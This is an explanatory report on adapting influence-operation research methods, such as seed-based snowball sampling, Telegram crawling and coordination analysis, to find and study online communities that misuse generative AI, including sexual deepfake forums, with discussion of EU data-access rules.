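# Using influence-operation research methods to monitor communities that misuse generative AI

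## What do influence-operation researchers do, and what is an AI misuse community?

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway a target audience, often by people who hide their identities. Governments used forged letters and front organisations for this long before the internet. Social media made these operations much easier to run, and after Russia's campaign around the 2016 US presidential election, a research field developed to expose them. Researchers collect public traces of accounts' activity, work out which accounts belong together, and use the evidence to infer who is behind them.

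An AI misuse community is a group whose members share tools, advice or output for harmful uses of generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. This problem has grown on the same platforms as influence operations since 2017, when journalists uncovered a Reddit forum whose users were putting celebrities' faces onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Influence-operation researchers already know how to follow evasive networks from one site to another, which should help them monitor these groups. But they built their methods to catch deception aimed at the public, and a misuse community may not deceive anyone or address the public.

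### Who investigates, and how

Some investigators work for the platforms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reported more than 200 takedowns since 2017, counting cyber-espionage and harassment networks as well as influence operations. In a takedown, a company removes accounts, channels or sites that it hosts. Meta removes a network all at once, because piecemeal removal makes it easier for the operators to come back. AI companies such as OpenAI now have similar teams.

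Outside the platforms, firms such as Graphika sell analysis of online networks. Think tanks do similar work. The Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, for example, spent part of 2025 mapping a family of Russian propaganda websites (DFRLab, 2025). Universities, journalists and a few independent analysts make up the rest. The American part of the field has shrunk. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024 and then closed under political pressure, according to *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* by DiResta, who used to work there. *The Past, Present and Future of the US Information Integrity Field* (Jackson, 2025) describes a field in disarray since January 2025, with a large funding gap and technology companies pulling back.

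A platform has telemetry, the data a company holds about use of its service, such as logins, payments and prompts. Outside researchers rely on open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means collecting and analysing publicly available information to answer a specific question. According to DiResta, platforms could see IP addresses and devices but only on their own services, while outside researchers could follow a campaign across several sites.

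A case from August 2026 shows the usual course of an investigation. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with social media posts that users had written with ChatGPT to promote a self-described expert institute in Israel. The investigators collected matching posts from five platforms and followed them to the institute's website. They checked 36 of its articles, found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, and noticed that one text used a Slavic word for traffic light in the name of Germany's "traffic-light coalition".

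The next step was attribution, a reasoned claim about who is responsible for an activity. OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". This is estimative language, fixed wording for how likely a judgment is and how much confidence it deserves. OpenAI said it could not determine how the operators were related to a handful of real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. It banned the accounts, published the case, and placed the campaign at the lower end of category three on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts.

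An outsider has to start without the prompts, usually from a seed, which is a known account, channel or search term used to look for others. In Graphika's *The #Americans - Season 2*, an October 2026 blog post on a long-running China-linked campaign called Spamouflage, one seed was an account that X had already removed. A newer account named the old one in its profile and told readers to follow the replacement. Posts in all three sets of activity that Graphika examined contained full-width punctuation, which is consistent with people typing English on Chinese-language keyboards.

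Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, reports that one account with more than 200,000 followers had been a Philippine culture page. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold it or lost control of it. Graphika can publish such findings, but only X can act on the accounts.

The best investigations have often combined evidence available to outside researchers with evidence only the platform has. In a Carnegie Endowment collection of essays by investigators, Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes his team's analysis of 3.6 million tweets from 940 accounts, which Twitter released in 2019. The team could see from the tweets that many accounts had once advertised things like Indonesian IT support, had switched to Chinese-language posts about the Hong Kong protests, and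 posted during Beijing office hours. Twitter added from its own records that some of the accounts connected from mainland Chinese IP addresses that the state's block on Twitter did not cover.

In the same collection, the analyst Elise Thomas tells newcomers to look for evidence against their own theory, since "People are weirder than you think" and odd behaviour may be authentic. Another contributor advises investigators to open new accounts without personal details where a platform's terms allow it. Such an account can become a persona, a false identity used online, and personas raise ethical problems that reading public posts does not.

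Investigators also compare cases by describing each actor's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the recurring ways in which the actor works, from the general to the specific. The most widely adopted catalogue of TTPs is DISARM, which borrows its layout from cybersecurity. It divides four phases (plan, prepare, execute, assess) into sixteen tactics, and the tactics into more than a hundred techniques (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025, *Influence Operations in Social Networks*). For example, replying to other people's posts is one technique for the tactic "Deliver content".

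### Actors, behaviour and content

Camille François proposed the field's most common way of sorting evidence while she was at Graphika. Her *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) separates three things that can make a campaign deceptive. Manipulative actors knowingly run covert campaigns and hide their identity and intent. Deceptive behaviour is the set of techniques, such as automated accounts and paid engagement, that lets a few people look like many. Harmful content is the material itself. She observed that, at the time, American public debate focused on actors, technology companies on behaviour, and governments on content.

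One of François's examples illustrates content, behaviour and actors. In September 2014, a group of Twitter accounts reported a toxic leak at a chemical plant in Louisiana. Officials soon established that the story was a hoax, which is a finding about content. Later it became clear that the accounts had worked together to imitate a local panic, which is a finding about behaviour. Platforms and the US government took some years to confirm the actor, a troll farm in Saint Petersburg called the Internet Research Agency. Findings typically come in this order. Anyone can judge a post, but François stresses that platforms see far more of behaviour and actors than outsiders do.

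Technology companies built much of their enforcement around behaviour because this let them act without ruling on political opinions. Their central concept is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while misleading others about who runs them. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy reserves the term for sophisticated cases in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators take active steps to avoid detection or to seem authentic. The posts can be true. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) defines "inauthentic" by the intent to deceive an audience, and notes that accurate facts can serve that intent.

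François's scheme later gained letters. EU DisinfoLab (2023) lists it as ABCDE, in which the last letter stands for effect.

When the scheme is applied to a forum for sexual deepfakes, content matters far more than actors or behaviour, because an intimate image of a real person made without consent is itself the abuse. The actors are mostly private individuals with no hidden sponsor. Their behaviour, the part of the scheme on which platforms have spent the most effort, may not be deceptive at all.

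### Communities organised around misuse

Of the communities that misuse AI, researchers have studied sexual deepfake forums most closely. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes "deepfake creation communities" as places where members get general and technical help with making deepfakes and newcomers learn from experienced users. Some have reached 100,000 members. When Reddit banned the original forum in February 2018, many members went to a dedicated website that combined a library of videos with a help forum. A community's move to another place or tool after a takedown is called displacement.

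Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, give the fullest picture of what such groups do. They analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, all from June to November 2025. They sorted the activity by role: making images, teaching, asking for images or tools, chatting, and advertising commercial "nudification" apps.

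The other kinds have a thinner research record:

- Builders of harmful character chatbots write descriptions that turn a general chatbot into a particular figure, such as a sexualised child or a companion that encourages self-starvation. They trade these descriptions and advice on making them work.
- Extremist image makers use image generators to produce propaganda, memes and glorifying pictures of attackers for a violent movement, and pass on tips for doing so.
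- Sellers of criminal AI services offer chatbots for fraud or malicious code, or resell stolen access to commercial models. They trade in the same markets as other cybercriminals. Ricaldi, Asanache and Allodi (2026), in *TeleHunt*, searched for criminal communities on the messaging app Telegram and gathered more than 172 million messages from 6,022 communities, though they were studying cybercrime in general rather than AI.

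A misuse community has members rather than staff, and they come together around misusing AI. A state agency that uses a chatbot for its ordinary propaganda work is different. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes operators who were probably staff at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They asked ChatGPT for comments in the voices of worried Americans, for images, and for code to manage logins on several platforms. The team used AI as an ordinary work tool. It had an employer, a brief and a target audience, so the older influence-operation research methods fit it well.

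Musulan and colleagues count online subcultures and extremist groups among the actors who run manipulation campaigns, so a misuse community, such as a group of extremist image makers, may later become part of an influence operation.

How much anyone can observe depends heavily on the type of model a group uses. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can see how people use it. In the data-centre case, OpenAI could read the prompts, the draft comments and the internal work reports that the operators uploaded for polishing, one of which discussed how to avoid detection on Facebook. People who misuse hosted models often look for a jailbreak, an input written to make a model ignore its safety rules, and each attempt passes through the provider's systems.

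An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run privately, so no company has a log of how it is used. Outsiders can sometimes see the tools that people share, however. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, mostly on one public model-sharing site, with just under 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of more than 2,000 that the study examined in detail, 96% targeted women. These figures don't show how many images were made, since a single download can yield any number of images or none. According to the study, many makers also probably keep their models on their own machines or share them privately, and the counts would miss these.

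The two kinds of tool tend to attract different users. Medeiros and colleagues found that 4chan users mentioned their most popular modified model 1,049 times, while Reddit users mentioned it only 18 times. Advertising for ready-made commercial apps was more common on Reddit. Those apps complicate the division between hosted and open-weight tools. They run on their operators' servers, so telemetry exists, but the operators profit from the abuse and have no reason to share it.

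### Where misuse communities differ from influence operations

Members of misuse communities usually want the images, chatbot or money they say they want, and they don't pose as someone else. Many hide their names. On 4chan, only about 4% of the comments that Medeiros and colleagues collected came from someone using a username. But anonymity is the default there and deceives nobody, whereas an influence operative in China who poses as an American mother makes a false claim that an investigator can try to disprove.

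There are exceptions on both sides. Sellers of nudification apps have the same motives as any spammer to pose as satisfied customers, and influence operations can contain honest people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian front organisation in Latin America whose local researchers apparently did not know whom they were working for. Still, methods that search for false identities and the coordination behind them may detect little in a forum where everyone is openly there for the same thing.

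Misuse of generative AI tends to happen in a private session between one person and a model. An influence operation has to reach an audience to work, so it leaves public evidence, but someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate doesn't have to post it. A forum shows only what its members choose to share. Medeiros and colleagues cite more than 30,000 reports in 2025 to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children about users who tried to generate child sexual abuse material. Such reports depend on someone who can see the prompt or the uploaded photograph, and that is nearly always the company running the service.

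Finally, AI misuse may do harm without an audience. Influence-operation researchers have learned, partly from their own field's mistakes, to ask whether anybody paid attention to a campaign before calling it dangerous. Their tools also focus on reach. Of the seven DISARM techniques that Pastor-Galindo and colleagues identify as specific to social networks, six are ways to show people messages or get others to share them, and only harassment can do harm with a single reader. Ding and colleagues count making an intimate image without consent as abuse, whether or not anyone shares it. A chatbot that coaches a teenager into starving herself harms her even if nobody else sees the conversation. Neither harm would show up in a measure of spread.

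## How are these communities found and recorded?

Nobody publishes a list of AI misuse communities, and Telegram has no central directory even of its ordinary channels (*TeleScope*, 2025). Researchers therefore build their own lists, usually by snowball sampling. They start with a few groups they already know or find by searching for telltale words, read the posts, and follow links and forwarded messages to new groups. They then decide which of the new groups belong in the study, save their contents, and repeat the process from the longer list.

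### Seeds and snowballs in propaganda research

When an influence operation runs websites, investigators can start from domain registration records, which show when someone registered a web address, through which company and sometimes under what name. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one record that names a Russian foundation reportedly tied to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late financier of the Internet Research Agency. Two sites can share a server or a registration company by chance, so analysts look for several matches across a cluster of sites, such as registration dates close together.

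For Telegram, Smith and colleagues use TGStat, a website that shows public channels' subscriber numbers, growth and posting frequency, along with a graph of which channels mention or forward one another. They describe a network of channels that were branded as local to Ukrainian cities such as Dnipro and reposted storylines from Russian-linked channels.

A forwarded Telegram message usually names the channel it came from, so researchers can follow forwards to find new channels. *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (2026), a study of Italian student protests, has an unusually clear rule for when to stop. Its crawler, a program that collects messages automatically, ranked newly found chats mainly by how many known chats referred to them. The researchers inspected the candidates by hand, added the relevant ones, and stopped when the highest-ranked candidates were no longer about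 the topic.

The choice of seeds can badly bias a sample. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) collected Telegram channels covering the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflict, starting from six seeds chosen to span pro-Western, pro-Russian and regional outlets. Only three of the six forwarded other channels' messages, and all three belonged to the pro-Russian or "alternative geopolitics" sphere, so the snowball sample, which grew through forwards, over-represented that sphere. To correct this, the study also used Telegram's public search, with equal numbers of terms for neutral, Israeli, Arab, Western and Iranian outlets and none for pro-Russian ones. The search added only 28 channels to a final collection of 195, but those 28 supplied half of all the messages about the conflict. Israeli channels were still scarce, because the large ones publish in Hebrew and the study covered English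 and Russian. A Graphika-style network map grown from the same seeds would have the same bias.

The choice of seeds seems to matter less in a very large crawl with no particular topic. *TeleScope* started from three lists of channels, which its researchers had picked by subscribers, by reach and by citations. The lists hardly overlapped, but 64,791 of the roughly 71,000 channels the team downloaded turned up from all three starting points, probably because so many chains of forwards run through the same large hubs.

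This is reassuring for studying big public channels, but it helps much less with a small group that no hub forwards. *TeraGram* (Golovin, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) started from the 100 largest political channels and discovered about 4.5 million channels and groups, but downloaded only about 712,000. It took the most-forwarded ones first, partly to protect people in smaller groups who might not expect a large audience. That rule is sensible for political discussion, but it would miss most small nudification groups.

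### The same steps with misuse communities

Misuse researchers often start with keyword searches. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of people who role-play with chatbots, found a few large Reddit communities by keyword, then used snowball sampling to find smaller ones. *Frictionless Love* (2026), on AI companions, found 70 candidate Reddit communities by keyword and kept seven. Neither study was about abuse, but researchers could look for builders of abusive chatbots the same way.

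Keyword searches bring in a lot of irrelevant material. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) looked at how criminals use "uncensored" language models, which lack the usual safety restrictions. The researchers searched three underground forums for 1,124 keywords taken from the names of such models and collected 16,106 listings. Filtering these with 145 terms related to language models and checking the remainder by hand left 32.

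For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for 13 terms, including "GPT", "prompt" and "model". After they dropped threads from before ChatGPT's release, 97,895 remained. They then used a language model to pick out the threads about using AI to write code or to hack, and it classified 97.3% as "other".

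When Hughes and colleagues read the threads themselves, they found that about 80% of those the model had picked were relevant, although its finer labels were almost always wrong. More seriously, the model had entirely missed other uses of AI that were far more common among the criminals, which the researchers found by reading random samples from the same archive. They concluded that the model could largely return only "what you already know to ask for".

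In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and found much on collection and analysis but little on verification. More than 20 of the studies raised concerns about AI inventing content, but researchers had measured how often this happened in only one open-source intelligence system.

Researchers then save a copy, because the original may disappear. 4chan deletes threads after a short time, so researchers depend on outside archives. Medeiros and colleagues, who studied sexual deepfake forums, took 813 threads from a 4chan archive and their Reddit posts from Arctic Shift, a project that stores old Reddit data. Because they used archives, they never visited the live forums or added to their traffic. The page code showed that about 119,000 of the 4chan comments contained images or videos, and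 the team did not view or save any of these files. They paraphrased the posts they cited and checked that nobody could find the originals by searching for the text. Evidence meant for a court needs stricter handling than these research data.

Archives can have gaps too. *Frictionless Love*, which also used Arctic Shift, checked the archive against 1,000 recent posts from each community, downloaded through Reddit's official interface.

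### TeleHunt: a test of the whole loop

TeleHunt, a tool Ricaldi and colleagues described in June 2026, is the most thorough test of these steps on criminal groups, but its results apply to AI misuse only by analogy.

The team began with 50 Telegram communities found in forum threads on the dark web, which people reach through anonymity software, and 50 found on the open web through TGStat. Some had disappeared by the time the search started, leaving 41 from the dark web and 45 from the open web.

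In each round, TeleHunt downloaded the last 30 days of text from every community on its list and skipped any with fewer than 30 messages. One language model classified each message as criminal or not, and another sorted the criminal messages into six market segments, such as fraud tools and personal data. TeleHunt counted a community as cybercriminal if at least 70% of its messages were classified as criminal.

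The tool then collected pointers to other communities, namely usernames that begin with @, invite links and forwarded messages. In its stricter setting, it followed a pointer only if at least half of the messages around it were criminal. The communities it found became the starting list for the next round, and the search ran for at most three rounds. Within two weeks, TeleHunt had found 6,022 communities and classed 3,471 of them, about 58%, as cybercriminal.

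The tool logged every step, so the team could reconstruct what the search would have found with different settings. They compared the yield, the share of pointers that led to a cybercriminal community.

| Seeds | Pointers followed | Pointers tried | Cybercriminal communities | Yield | Pointers that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open web | Invite links only | 4,935 | 1,951 | 40% | 34% |
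| Open web | Handles and forwards | 275 | 94 | 34% | 24% |
| Open web | All three | 8,474 | 2,025 | 24% | 49% |
| Dark web | Invite links only | 3,187 | 1,145 | 36% | 41% |
| Dark web | Handles and forwards | 451 | 84 | 19% | 34% |
| Dark web | All three | 5,912 | 1,292 | 22% | 48% |

Invite links affected yield by far the most. In a regression across all the settings, every combination that included links had a significantly higher yield than handles and forwards together. Handles alone and forwards alone did no better than the pair. The one apparent exception in the table is the 34% yield for handles and forwards from open-web seeds, but that search ran out of pointers after 275 and found only 94 criminal communities.

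Other choices mattered less. Open-web seeds raised the yield a little. The stricter setting may have helped slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.063). Letting the search continue for one extra round through non-criminal communities had no detectable effect.

Following pointers quickly also matters, because each week of age raised a pointer's odds of failing by almost half. The regression gives links about 90% lower odds of failing. This seems to conflict with the last column, where link-only searches failed more often than handles and forwards did. One possible reason is that link searches went on to later rounds than the others, and pointers failed more often in those rounds.

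Ricaldi and colleagues tested the classifiers on messages held back from training, and the model that judged criminality was right 99% of the time. In a harder check, readers looked at up to 30 messages from each of 200 communities, 100 per seed set, and chose each community's market segment by hand. They agreed with the tool on 74% of the communities from dark-web seeds and 71% of those from open-web seeds. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69 and 0.65, respectively.

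Most disagreements were between cyberattacks and fraud tools, which doesn't affect the total of 3,471 because both are crimes. The 70% cut-off might affect the total, but the team left testing other cut-offs for future work.

### What the loop misses

Keyword searches fail when a community changes its words. Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums*, studied 18 years of posts from an invite-only hacking forum in Russian and English. Their software grouped paragraphs by meaning and listed the typical words of each group, so that an unfamiliar term appeared next to words that explained it. For example, it listed "hvnc" beside "desktop", "login" and "botnet", and outside sources confirmed that this is a way of secretly controlling an infected computer. A person still has to go through thousands of candidate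 words, and the software did not connect "keilogger" with "keylogger".

Searching in only one language also misses material. In the same forum, 306 groups of Russian paragraphs had no counterpart in English, and at most 30% of authors wrote in both languages. An English search would have missed a detailed Russian guide to breaking into a computer's start-up software, because in English there was only a request for help.

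Closed groups are harder to cover. Mischinger and colleagues left out one of the forum's 53 sections because only its most privileged members could enter. In TeleHunt's results, between 73% and 97% of the communities were public, and fewer than 4% required an administrator's approval. This may mean that Telegram's criminal markets are fairly open, but it could equally result from the method, because groups that vet their members have less reason to advertise where they can be found. *Discord Unveiled* (2025), a large dataset from the chat service Discord, covers only servers listed in the service's public Discovery tab.

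Channels and messages can be deleted before, during and after a study. *Brazilian Social Media Anti-vaccine Information Disorder Dataset* (2026) started from channels named in earlier studies and found that some no longer existed. In TeraGram, some messages have been replaced by a notice that the channel broke Telegram's rules. Medeiros and colleagues had to stop collecting in November 2025 because the 4chan community moved to another board, whose archive was much harder to copy. They also left out a board where they knew of similar activity because its archives forbid automated collection.

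Researchers cannot reach some groups from the seeds they already know. Much early research on sexual deepfakes looked at Reddit and one well-known dedicated website. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) collected posts from two other sites, which it does not name, and counted 104,418 on one and 359,400 on the other over 48 weeks. An earlier study had counted 48,734 on the well-known site. The studies may have counted posts differently, but researchers who treated that site as the centre of the activity would have missed a great deal.

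### Why these counts don't measure how common misuse is

The number of groups a search finds depends on its seeds, the number of rounds and the cut-off for including a group. TeleHunt almost never found the same community twice, with rediscoveries at most 3% in any setting and close to zero for open-web seeds. If its three rounds had found most of the criminal communities on Telegram, the search would have kept finding the same ones. The total is therefore probably far higher than the 3,471 it found, but the data don't show how much higher.

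Counts of groups and posts are also poor estimates of the number of people involved. The forum that Mischinger and colleagues studied had about 85,000 registered members, but about 34,000 had ever posted. Only 53.7% of the messages in TeraGram are unique, partly because advertisers post the same text repeatedly. None of these totals include private use.

A tool that is easy to use can cause a lot of harm without a community around it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) cites an estimate that people made 3 million sexualised images with the chatbot Grok in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Users did not need an invite link or a tutorial, and a crawl of forums would have recorded only the activity that people discussed there.

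Trends can also mislead. Golovin and colleagues downloaded each channel once, at different times over seven months. Channels downloaded later contributed more recent messages, which distorts the apparent volume of posts in those months. The data of Medeiros and colleagues end on the day the community moved, so a careless plot would make the move look like a collapse.

Researchers can still use counts to answer narrower questions. Hughes and colleagues drew random samples from a fixed archive, which lets a researcher estimate how much of the AI discussion in that archive concerns a given use. The estimate applies only to the archived forums.

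### Access to platform data in 2026

Finding and recording these communities depends on what data platforms let outsiders collect, and platforms have been allowing less. Smith and colleagues write that restrictions platforms placed in 2024 and 2025 on their APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data, have hindered open-source investigation. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* used Reddit's interface for researchers, which withheld the most recent seven months of posts. A researcher relying on that interface would learn about seven months late that a community had started using a new tool or moved elsewhere.

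According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), Bluesky's data are open to anyone, TikTok requires an application for access, and X charges unless European law obliges it to provide data free.

That law is the EU's Digital Services Act, and the relevant part is Article 40. It applies to services that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining VLOP*, stresses that this is a test of size and not a finding of wrongdoing. Article 40 gives researchers two routes:

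- Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data and has applied since 2023. Researchers apply to the platform itself.
- For data that are not public, researchers must pass a vetting process. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) dates the detailed rules to July 2025 and the opening of the application portal to October 2025. National regulators oversee the requests, and applicants have to disclose their funding and explain how they will handle the data.

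Both routes are for research into "systemic risks" in the EU. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, so a study of sexual deepfakes should qualify.

Requesting public data from platforms has worked poorly so far. *Puppets or partners?* cites evidence that platforms delay or refuse requests. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested what successful applicants receive. They ran controlled accounts on TikTok and Instagram during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, saved more than 4,000 posts recommended to those accounts, and looked for the same posts through the official research interfaces. Up to about half of the posts were missing, as were up to about 83% of the accompanying details, such as information about a post's context.

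Both companies have since changed what they release, so the gaps may be different now. The Act still doesn't define "publicly accessible data", which leaves the platforms to interpret it. The Commission has fined X 120 million euros, partly for failing to give researchers enough access, and has preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach.

The vetted route is newer. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) expected the first decisions in late February 2026 and predicted a slow process. Applicants have to say exactly which data are necessary, and *Puppets or partners?* warns that researchers may not know enough about a platform's records to do that. This is a particular problem for research on hidden communities, because researchers can hardly specify the records of a group they have not yet found.

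For misuse research, the most important change came on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated Reddit, the gaming platform Roblox and ChatGPT. They have until the end of December to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026). Researchers who study nudification advertising on Reddit should then have a legal claim to data they have so far taken from volunteer archives. Article 40 does not help people who study small deepfake sites, because those sites fall far below the size threshold.

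The Digital Services Act's platform rules cover services that spread information to the public, so on a messaging service they can apply to public channels but not to private chats. Article 40's data access rules apply only if the Commission has designated the service. In practice, researchers study Telegram so much because they can download the full history of any public channel through its own API.

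The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the resulting duties, including data access, apply to its search function. That function has 159.1 million users in the EU, only some of ChatGPT's users there. A conversation in which someone tries to produce abusive material may not involve a search, and it isn't public, so the 40(12) route would not cover it. The vetted route might cover records connected with search. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service.

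## Does coordination analysis work on people who are not pretending?

Coordination analysis searches a community's posts for accounts that behave so alike that one person or team may be running them. Investigators of influence operations rely on it heavily because a campaign is often a few operators pretending to be many people. But the technique measures similarity, and members of a forum can behave alike simply because they share an interest.

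### The standard algorithm

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the procedure that many later studies follow. The researcher first guesses what a hidden operator would find hard to avoid, such as posting the same links or retweeting the same messages from several accounts.

Each account then becomes a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every item that anyone in the data set shared. Each entry is the number of times the account shared the item, multiplied by the weight ln(N/df), where N is the number of accounts and df is the number that shared the item. The weight is high for rare items and zero for an item that every account shared.

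The researcher compares each pair of accounts by cosine similarity. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies the two accounts' entries for each item, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the two accounts shared the same items in the same proportions, and 0 if they shared no items.

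Suppose there are 100 accounts, and three of them, A, B and C, each shared some of these links once:

| Link | Accounts that shared it | Weight | Shared by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular link 1 | 50 | ln(100/50) = 0.693 | A, B, C |
| Popular link 2 | 40 | ln(100/40) = 0.916 | C |
| Rare link 1 | 2 | ln(100/2) = 3.912 | A, B |
| Rare link 2 | 2 | ln(100/2) = 3.912 | A, B |

A and B have identical vectors, so they score 1.0. A and C share only the first popular link, which contributes 0.693² = 0.480. A's vector has length 5.576 and C's has length 1.149, so their score is 0.480 / (5.576 × 1.149), or about 0.075. Without the weights, A and C would have scored 0.41.

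The researcher then cuts the weak ties and inspects the clusters that remain. In a study of tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war, Pacheco and colleagues used retweets as the shared item. They dropped accounts with fewer than ten retweets and kept the strongest 0.5% of ties. Two of the remaining clusters stood out, one retweeting messages in favour of the White Helmets and the other messages against them.

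The minimum of ten matters because cosine similarity doesn't measure how much evidence there is. Two accounts that had each shared only the first popular link would also score 1.0.

### What a high score means

If A and B come from a propaganda data set, their score of 1.0 suggests that one operator runs both. In a hobby forum, the same score may mean that two people copied their links from the same guide.

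Pacheco and colleagues assume that authentic users are "somewhat independent of each other" and treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. That assumption is reasonable for strangers discussing an election but poor for a deepfake forum, where many people work through the same tutorials with the same tools.

The procedure can flag honest people who post about politics, too. Pacheco and colleagues also looked for accounts that posted the same sequence of hashtags on the same day around the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest cluster on one day contained 404 accounts that all posted through "Backfire Trump", an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The researchers warn that share buttons on news sites could cause the same problem because they generate identical messages, and that the procedure doesn't show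 whether coordination is malicious or authentic.

Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, applied the procedure to 4.5 million tweets from the start of the war. They were much stricter about ties, keeping only one in 100,000, and found 11 groups with a total of 541 accounts. They checked the 191 posts that these groups had amplified most and judged 12 of them misleading, all concentrated in three groups. Most of the other groups were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian mobilisation.

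In one group, every account had pasted the same call for restraint from a campaign by a Quaker lobbying organisation. Elmas and colleagues suspect that a network of automated accounts was involved, because these accounts had written almost nothing else and retweeted heavily. But supporters also paste identical text when a charity gives them something to post, and the researchers could not tell from the posts whether these accounts were supporters or bots.

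Coordination analysis generally has difficulty telling authentic from inauthentic coordination. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, define coordinated behaviour as exceptional similarity in what users do, whether or not they are authentic. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) describes good results at finding coordination but only limited results at making this distinction. In a misuse community, where most members are who they appear to be, most of the work is making that distinction.

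### Why most flagged pairs can be wrong

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when the behavior it is meant to detect is rare. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 accounts. Suppose that 1% of them, about 50 pairs, share an operator, which is roughly what you would get if one person ran ten of the accounts. If the test catches 90% of those pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag about 45 real pairs and about 245 false ones, so only about 15% of the flagged pairs are real.

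These inputs are assumptions, but both would probably be worse for a hobby forum. Someone who wants help with an image generator has little reason to run ten accounts, so fewer pairs of accounts should share an operator, and members following the same guides should cause more false alarms. If 0.1% of pairs shared an operator and the test wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, fewer than one in a hundred flagged pairs would actually share an operator.

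Keeping only the strongest ties reduces false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged 0.5% of the unrelated pairs instead of 5%, and still caught 90% of the real ones, about 64% of flagged pairs would be real. But a rule such as "keep the top 0.5%" returns the most similar accounts in any data set, even one in which nobody runs two accounts. Pacheco and colleagues proposed randomly shuffling the data to calculate how often chance alone would produce each tie, but left this for later work.

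A second kind of evidence helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. In the original example, 15% of the pairs flagged by one test are real. Among pairs also flagged by a second, independent test with the same error rates, the share would be about 77%. But two people who copied the same guide will probably share its links, its wording and the tool it recommends, so three measures of similarity may all reflect the guide.

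Tests on real campaigns show the same problem. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier on the coordination networks of ten campaigns that Twitter had exposed and four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, British MPs, academics and random accounts. On later activity by groups it had trained on, its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, reached 0.985. On unfamiliar groups, precision fell to 0.60 when campaigns made up about a third of the test cases, and to 0.28 when they made up about a ninth. The classifier also trained on fewer campaigns in the 0.28 test, so rarity alone doesn't explain the drop.

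Some of the false alarms came from people who were coordinating openly. The classifier repeatedly misclassified members of Congress as a campaign on the days of the 2019 State of the Union address and the president's declaration of a national emergency, and it did the same with British MPs on Remembrance Sunday.

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) tested common detection methods on 32 campaigns that Twitter had exposed, using equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts. Each method received an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign) with recall (the share of campaign accounts that are flagged) and equals 1 when both are perfect. The method based on shared retweets averaged 0.53. It scored at least 0.95 on four campaigns, zero on nine, and between 0.56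 and 0.79 on the remaining 19. Flagging every account in such a sample would score 0.67.

The paper's own method did better, averaging 0.88. It writes each account's actions as a string of letters, splits the string wherever the account pauses for more than an hour, and measures how much the account's behaviour changes from one session to the next. But it was trained on labelled accounts, which a researcher looking at a new forum doesn't have. The half-and-half samples also make every method look better than it would in a community where hidden operators are rare.

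Jackson and Smith warn in *What It Takes to Investigate Influence Operations* that platforms may censor authentic users whom investigators wrongly link to an operation.

### Office hours in Beijing

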